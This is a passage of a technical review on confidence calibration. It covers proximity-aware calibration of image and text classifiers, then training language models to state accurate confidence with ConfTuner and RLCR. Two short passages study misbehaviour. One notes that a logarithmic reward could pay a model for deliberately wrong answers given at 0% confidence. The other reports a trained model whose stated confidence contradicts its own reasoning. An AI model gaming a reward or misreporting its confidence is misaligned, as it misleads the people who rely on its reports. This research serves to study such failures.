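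The guarantee holds for any way of forming the bins, so it isn't evidence for using proximity in particular. It also doesn't ensure a lower ECE, and it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

### Gains and failures

Xiong and colleagues tested ProCal on images and text, applying it after several existing methods, including histogram binning and multi-isotonic regression. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Multi-isotonic regression fits a rising curve from old probabilities to new ones. The table shows errors multiplied by 100.

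| Data and network | Confidence before ProCal | ECE, before → after | PIECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | Raw | 4.85 → 0.78 | 4.91 → 1.51 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 2.03 → 0.70 | 2.34 → 1.43 |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-50 | Multi-isotonic regression | 1.05 → 0.98 | 1.63 → 1.64 |
| Yahoo Answers, RoBERTa | Temperature scaling | 0.50 → 0.42 | 2.22 → 1.34 |
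| ImageNet-Sketch, ViT | Temperature scaling | 7.60 → 2.38 | 7.95 → 3.27 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ViT | Multi-isotonic regression | 0.28 → 1.22 | 4.24 → 2.73 |
| ImageNet, ViT | Histogram binning | 4.69 → 6.88 | 7.32 → 7.76 |

The largest gain on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species have few examples, came from multi-isotonic regression, which doesn't use proximity. It lowered PIECE from 4.91 to 1.63, and adding ProCal made no further difference. The result on Yahoo Answers, where the task is to sort questions by topic, is stronger evidence for using proximity. Temperature scaling had already lowered ECE to 0.50 but left PIECE at 2.22, and ProCal lowered that to 1.34.

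The results for sketches with multi-isotonic regression look like a real case of the two-group example. Judged by ECE alone, calibration was almost perfect at 0.28, but PIECE was 4.24. ProCal raised ECE to 1.22 and lowered PIECE to 2.73, so someone who looked only at ECE would have concluded that it made calibration worse.

Both measures got worse when ProCal was applied after histogram binning on the ViT. Histogram binning was a bad starting point, since the network's raw confidence had an ECE of only 1.18, but ProCal can't be relied on to correct errors that another method introduces.

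ProCal adds little time per image. In a test on one graphics card, processing an image took 5.60 milliseconds without ProCal, 5.70 with Bin-Mean-Shift and 6.29 with Density-Ratio Calibration. ProCal also needs stored examples for its neighbour search. For ImageNet, these were the feature vectors of 25,000 images, which could be a problem on small devices.

### How much of PIECE is noise

Noise in the bins raises PIECE just as it raises ECE, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score above zero on a finite test set. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this effect folding, because taking absolute values turns chance errors in both directions into positive gaps.

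Noise alone would give a PIECE of about 0.014 on iNaturalist, according to a rough estimate that is not from Xiong and colleagues. The test set has 50,000 images, so each of the 150 bins has about 333. If a prediction is right with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p). If this variance averages 0.1, the measured accuracy of a bin has a standard error of √(0.1 / 333) = 0.017. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard error, which gives 0.014. An average variance of 0.05 would give a PIECE of 0.010, and 0.15 would give 0.017.

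On the same scale, the corrected PIECE values are 0.0151 for raw confidence and 0.0143 for temperature-scaled confidence. Both could be almost entirely noise, so they don't show how much proximity bias remains, and the difference between them means little. But the fall from 0.0491 to 0.0151 is far too large for noise to explain, and the noise estimate doesn't affect the evidence from the 504 models, which used a different measure. ECE is less affected by noise because it has only 15 bins, for which the same assumptions give about 0.004.

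*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also notes that PIECE has noisier bins than ECE and describes estimators that subtract the expected noise from ECE. The same could be done for PIECE. Another option would be to shuffle the proximity values among predictions in the same confidence bin and recompute PIECE. Only the excess over the shuffled value would reflect proximity.

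Noise matters even more when researchers compare demographic groups, because these often differ in size, while PIECE's bins are all about the same size. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* mentions a comparison in which the smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. In such a case, folding alone can make calibration look substantially worse for the smaller group.

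### Other ways to calibrate within subgroups

Fairness is one of the motives for ProCal. Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical dark-skinned patient with a 40% risk of skin cancer whom a model classifies as healthy with 98% confidence because its training data included few similar patients. In an experiment on skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that adjusting for how unusual an image is improved a classifier's performance across skin-tone groups, without information about which group a patient belonged to.

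Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is more demanding because it requires calibration in every subgroup that a chosen family of rules can pick out, such as patients over 60 or women who smoke. Xiong and colleagues describe ProCal as a specific version of this idea, with subgroups based only on proximity. This makes ProCal simpler, but proximity won't separate two groups of people who are equally rare in the data.

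A classifier's accuracy can depend on an input's position in feature space as well as on density. Suppose the sparse half in the earlier example consists of two equally sparse regions, and the classifier is right 30% of the time in one and 70% in the other. ProCal would ideally give both a confidence of 0.5. PIECE would then be 0, although the confidence would be off by 20 percentage points in each region.

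Local calibration addresses this by comparing each prediction with outcomes for nearby examples. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2025) extends it from the top prediction to the probabilities of all classes. The method learns new features and probabilities that agree better with the class frequencies among nearby examples. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average local error by 36%. Sparse regions, however, have few examples from which to estimate those frequencies. ProCal partly avoids this problem by pooling examples from sparse regions across the feature space.

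Density-aware calibration is closer to ProCal. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, published it four months earlier. It sets a separate temperature for each input:

T = w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L

Each s is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, measured at one of L layers of the network. The weights on the distances can't be negative, so an input farther from the training data never gets a lower temperature. ProCal measures distance at only one layer, but it can learn any relationship between confidence, proximity and accuracy found in the held-out data.

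Tomani and colleagues designed their method for data that differ from the training data. They averaged ECE over ordinary ImageNet images and five levels of corruption. For a ResNet-152, adding their method to temperature scaling lowered the average from 4.47% to 3.48%. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it made almost no difference (8.80% against 8.77%), and adding it to one other calibration method raised ECE from 11.02% to 15.01%. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) says that methods of this kind still need more tests on real-world changes in data rather than artificial corruptions.

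### Independent tests of ProCal

The most informative outside test of ProCal is in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, which compares it with a rival approach called Top-versus-All. Top-versus-All calibrates only the probability that the prediction is correct, rather than the probability of every class, and doesn't use proximity. The comparison uses ProCal's published code and four of the ImageNet models from the original paper. The table shows Top-versus-All with histogram binning and the best ProCal combination for each model, which always used multi-isotonic regression. Errors are again multiplied by 100.

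| Network | ECE, ProCal | ECE, Top-versus-All | PIECE, ProCal | PIECE, Top-versus-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT | 0.61 | 0.44 | 1.41 | 1.70 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.83 | 0.64 | 2.08 | 3.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 |
| ViT | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.59 | 1.20 |

Top-versus-All has lower ECE than ProCal on all four networks and lower PIECE on two. For the ResNet-50 and the ViT, proximity therefore seems to add little once an ordinary method has calibrated the confidence well. For the Mixer, however, PIECE is 3.17 with Top-versus-All and 2.08 with ProCal, a gap that noise probably doesn't explain. The two approaches could also be combined, since ProCal can take its input from any calibration method.

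*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) tests Density-Ratio Calibration on a harder problem, in which CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, is fine-tuned on some of ImageNet's classes and tested on the others. Density-Ratio Calibration reduced ECE on the new classes from 10.69% to 8.08%. A method based on how far the new class names lie from the familiar ones reduced it to 5.67%, and the two together reduced it to 3.29%. Unfamiliar images and unfamiliar class names therefore seem to be partly separate sources of overconfidence.

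In the same test, inference time rose from 0.12 to 15.88 seconds, a much larger slowdown than Xiong and colleagues reported. The two results may still be compatible. Xiong and colleagues measured an extra 0.69 milliseconds per image, which would add up to about 17 seconds over 25,000 images, so the later timings may cover a whole test set and leave out most of the network's own running time.

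## Since mid-2023: from classifiers to language models

ProCal needs a probability for the network's prediction and a feature vector for the input. A company that sells access to a closed language model may release neither, so users see only text. Xiong, Deng and colleagues left generative models to future work in the ProCal paper.

Open-ended answers are difficult even when the probabilities are available. A classifier picks from a fixed list, so its confidence applies to one definite claim. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each probability is only for the next token. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have different token probabilities. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word fits the words around it.

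Verbalized confidence, such as "80%" written after an answer, avoids both problems because anyone can ask any model for it and it refers to the answer's meaning. But nothing in a language model's usual training makes the number accurate.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Xiong and colleagues divide the task into three parts. The first is prompting, in which the user may ask the model to reason step by step, to give several guesses with a probability for each, or to judge the answer in a separate chat. The second is sampling, in which the user asks the question several times, perhaps reworded or with a misleading hint. The third is aggregation, which turns the responses into one score, such as the share that agree with the original answer.

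They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, all now obsolete. With a plain prompt, the models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE over eight datasets was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4, but even GPT-4 had an AUROC of only 0.627. Better prompts improved calibration more than they improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sampling several responses improved ranking more. Using agreement among five responses raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927.

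Studies from 2026 find that the best models have improved a great deal, though overconfidence is still common. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable without local knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences aren't due to calibration alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The study did not include the newest models of late 2026.

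Calibration also varies with task difficulty. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Small open models are much worse calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

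Sampling also keeps its advantage in at least one setting, questions about tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.81 for methods that compare several responses and 0.62 for methods that rely on the model's self-assessment. However, the comparison methods need several responses per question and can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

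### ConfTuner: training with a Brier score over tokens

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to state its confidence more accurately, whereas prompting leaves the model unchanged. Earlier training methods needed a target confidence for each answer, which researchers estimated from repeated sampling, accuracy on similar questions or another model's judgment. ConfTuner needs only a label showing whether the answer was right.

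1. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence.
2. Where the number should come, the method reads the logits of the 101 tokens for 0 to 100. A softmax over these alone gives q₀ to q₁₀₀, the model's probability of stating each confidence.
3. A grader marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
4. The method computes the tokenized Brier score and adjusts the model's weights to lower it:

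loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/N)², with N = 100

Each term is the ordinary Brier score for stating i%, weighted by the probability that the model would state it. If the answer is wrong and the model puts 90% of its probability on "99%" and 10% on "5%", the loss is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.88. Moving all the probability to "5%" would cut the loss to 0.0025.

Li and colleagues prove that this loss is a proper scoring rule for verbalized confidence, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model always states the available number nearest its true chance of being right. If that chance is η and the model states p, the expected cost is

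η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the second grows with the distance between p and η, so the token nearest η has the lowest loss. The whole loss is a weighted average of the individual tokens' losses, so it is lowest when all the probability is on the token nearest η.

For an answer with a two-in-three chance of being right (η = 0.667), the expected losses are as follows.

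| What the model states | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always 67% | 0.222 |
| Always 99% | 0.327 |
| 47% half the time, 87% half the time | 0.262 |
| 100% two thirds of the time, 0% one third | 0.444 |

The third row has the right average confidence, but the loss also penalizes the spread. Ordinary language-model training would push a model toward the last row if the correct text were "100" after a right answer and "0" after a wrong one. A model trained this way and set to produce its most likely token would output "100" whenever its chance of being right was above one half.

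The proof identifies the best possible outcome but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. A single example always pushes the confidence towards 0% or 100%. The model learns to output 67% only by training on many questions that appear equally hard to it and getting about two thirds of them right.

### How well ConfTuner works

Li and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They tested the models on other HotpotQA questions and on four other datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA (general knowledge), StrategyQA (questions with unstated reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama used the scale from 0 to 100, while Qwen and Ministral used 0 to 9. The table gives averages over the five datasets. The baselines are LACIE and SaySelf,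 which are also training methods, and Ensemble, which averages the confidences from three prompts.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, best rival | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, original | AUROC, best rival | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.674 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.340 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.686 |
| Ministral | 0.439 | 0.368 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.681 |

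ConfTuner has the best average in every case, but not the best result on every dataset. On StrategyQA, Qwen's ECE was 0.123 with Ensemble and 0.182 with ConfTuner. On GSM8K, ConfTuner left Qwen's ECE almost unchanged (0.131 before, 0.130 after), and LACIE and SaySelf did slightly better. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.515 with ConfTuner, hardly better than chance, and 0.622 with Ensemble.

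Qwen's result is the most puzzling. Its ECE on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, while Llama's fell from 0.480 to 0.041. The coarser scale can't explain the difference, because Llama still reached an ECE of 0.061 with that scale.

The choice of training questions also matters. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead, its average ECE was 0.148 rather than 0.108, and when they trained it on HotpotQA, it was 0.231. The improvement carries over to other ways of expressing confidence. The Llama version trained on percentages ranked its answers better than the original model when it had to say "high", "medium" or "low", with an average AUROC of 0.651 against 0.572.

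Training ConfTuner took 4 minutes on four graphics cards, compared with 26 for LACIE and 120 for SaySelf, and needed only one response per question.

### Putting the confidence to use

Li and colleagues tried three uses for the trained models.

- **Self-correction.** The model keeps answers with a confidence above 50% and revises the rest. On HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, the Qwen version of ConfTuner gained more accuracy from this than its rivals, some of which lost accuracy. A model that gives low confidence to right answers may replace them with wrong ones.
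- **Passing hard questions on.** Llama sends its 100 to 400 least confident answers to GPT-4o, a stronger model. For the same number of referrals, ConfTuner's choices raised final accuracy by up to 9.3% more on HotpotQA and 5.5% more on TruthfulQA than the original Llama's choices. With a fixed number of referrals, only the ranking matters, so this is evidence of better failure detection rather than better calibration.
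- **Judging a closed model.** Llama learns to state a confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but most of that gain came from StrategyQA, and on the other four datasets it rose by less than 0.02.

The third use partly solves the problem of closed models because it needs only GPT-4o's text. Its small gains in AUROC suggest that it corrects GPT-4o's general overconfidence more than it identifies particular mistakes.

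The group has also used uncertainty to choose which questions a language model asks. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024), Hu, Liu and colleagues have the model propose several questions, for example to a patient, and simulate the possible replies. The model then asks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

### Reinforcement learning and an outside test

The main alternative to ConfTuner is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates whole responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called RLCR, in which the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. Unlike ConfTuner, RLCR trains the answer and the reasoning as well as the confidence.

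A model would gain nothing from this reward by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. If it states its confidence honestly, an answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would sometimes favor deliberately wrong answers. An honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

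RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 on a version of HotpotQA and an average of 0.21 on six other datasets, using a Qwen model of the same generation and size as ConfTuner's. ConfTuner's Qwen figures are 0.42 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.25 on its four other datasets. The comparison isn't controlled, because Damani and colleagues started from a different checkpoint, trained on 20,000 examples and removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, which gave the model visible reasons to be unsure.

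Other studies disagree about how well reinforcement learning works. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that it achieves an ECE of 0.036 on factual questions, lower than rescaling the confidence or training on relabeled examples. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that RLCR's confidences still cluster at high values, and that RLCR has a lower ECE than the paper's own method only on familiar kinds of question.

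Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain the clustering in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They prove that training pushes each confidence value up or down in proportion to the probability the model already gives it. A model that almost never outputs "30%" therefore learns very slowly to output it. With RLCR alone, their Qwen3-8B model had an ECE of 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 on other reasoning tasks. A preliminary round of supervised training on a wide range of confidences reduced these to 0.086 and 0.182.

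The same algebra applies to ConfTuner, although Wang and colleagues don't say so. Their objective for the confidence is the tokenized Brier score with its sign reversed. ConfTuner computes the loss over all 101 tokens, so it avoids the noise of sampling them, but a token with a tiny probability still gets only a tiny update. This might explain why Qwen improved so little on HotpotQA. Nobody has tested that explanation, but a simple first step would be to check the original model's probabilities for low confidence values.

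Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful independent test of ConfTuner in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-14B, a newer model that reasons before answering, on TriviaQA and tested it on three other sets of factual questions. On those sets, ConfTuner cut average ECE from 0.542 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.815. It had the highest AUROC and lowest Brier score of any method they tried, though their own method had a slightly lower ECE (0.099). The ConfTuner result comes from a single training run, but it is strong support because it was reported by a group with a rival method.

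Xi and colleagues also found that the model trained with ConfTuner sometimes stated a final confidence that contradicted its reasoning. In a typical case, its reasoning put its confidence at around 60%, but its final number was 20%. About 22% of responses mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from it by more than 20 points. The original model had the same mismatch in only 0.5% of such responses. ConfTuner trains only the final number, so nothing makes the reasoning match it.

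In the same setting, Xi and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a reward like RLCR's. After 437 steps, the average stated confidence was still above 0.9. They tuned these runs only lightly, so this isn't a fair test of RLCR, but the result fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of why high confidences persist.

### What carried over from the classifier research

Shared authors are the clearest link between the work on classifiers and the work on language models. Miao Xiong, who led NeighborAgg and ProCal, also led the 2023 study of prompting and co-authored ConfTuner. Hooi is the last author on both language-model papers. The 2023 study also reuses the earlier measures. It treats calibration and failure prediction as separate tasks, scores them with ECE and AUROC, and cites the NeighborAgg paper when it introduces them.

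Scoring rules are another link. Li and colleagues say they wanted a loss that would do for confidence expressed in text what proper scoring rules do for classifiers. ProCal's theory also used the Brier score, but ConfTuner doesn't cite ProCal, so a direct influence would be a guess. Using Llama to judge GPT-4o may owe something to inter-model latent agreement, which used a second network to check a classifier, but that is also only an inference.

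The use of neighbours in feature space did not carry over to language models. ConfTuner does not measure how close a question is to other questions. This is unavoidable for closed models, but the internal vectors of open models contain useful evidence. Xi and colleagues trained a simple linear predictor on the vector that Qwen3-14B computes just before it answers. On EntityQuestions, a dataset not used to train the predictor, the predictor's ECE was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence.

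That predictor can also be overconfident. When Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of how Xi and colleagues ordered the choices, the predictor still gave an average confidence of 0.67, and the model's stated confidence was 0.89. A question's distance to other questions might help identify such errors, but not if the model's misconceptions concern ordinary questions.
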